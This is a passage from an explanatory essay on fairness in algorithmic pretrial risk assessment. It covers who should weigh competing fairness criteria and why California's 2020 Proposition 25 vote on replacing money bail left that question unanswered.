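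This would rule out careless designs and require a court to explain its choice. But the court could defend any of the three options, so a defendant who would go free under B would have no grounds for complaint if the court picked A after careful thought. Bambauer and Zarsky wrote mainly for companies that have to build something before the law is clear. A court or legislature has the authority to set the priorities itself, and the people it detains can reasonably expect it to do so. Bambauer and Zarsky quote the statistician Richard Berk as writing that "it falls to stakeholders to do the required balancing" through legal and legislative procedures.

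### What Californians voted on

California's voters decided whether the state would replace money bail with risk assessment. The legislature had passed the plan in 2018, but the bail industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25, and about 56% of voters rejected the plan in November 2020.

Both sides of the campaign had arguments based on fairness. Supporters could answer the charge that the tools were discriminatory by pointing out that money bail keeps people in jail because they are poor. According to Zhang, two formerly incarcerated men who wanted to overhaul the bail system wrote the bill that led to the proposal.

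The ballot question also combined several issues besides fairness: whether defendants should be able to buy their release, whether the bail bond business should survive, how much power judges should have to detain people, and whether the new system was worth its cost to the public. Someone who distrusted algorithms and someone who wanted to keep money bail would both have voted no. Voters were not asked which definition of fairness a tool should meet, so supporters of either calibration or equal error rates could have been on either side.

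The vote did not remove risk scores from the state's courts either. Zhang reported in 2022 that 49 of California's 58 counties were using pretrial risk tools. Defendants in those counties could face both a risk score and money bail, and the voters had not told the counties what would make a score fair.
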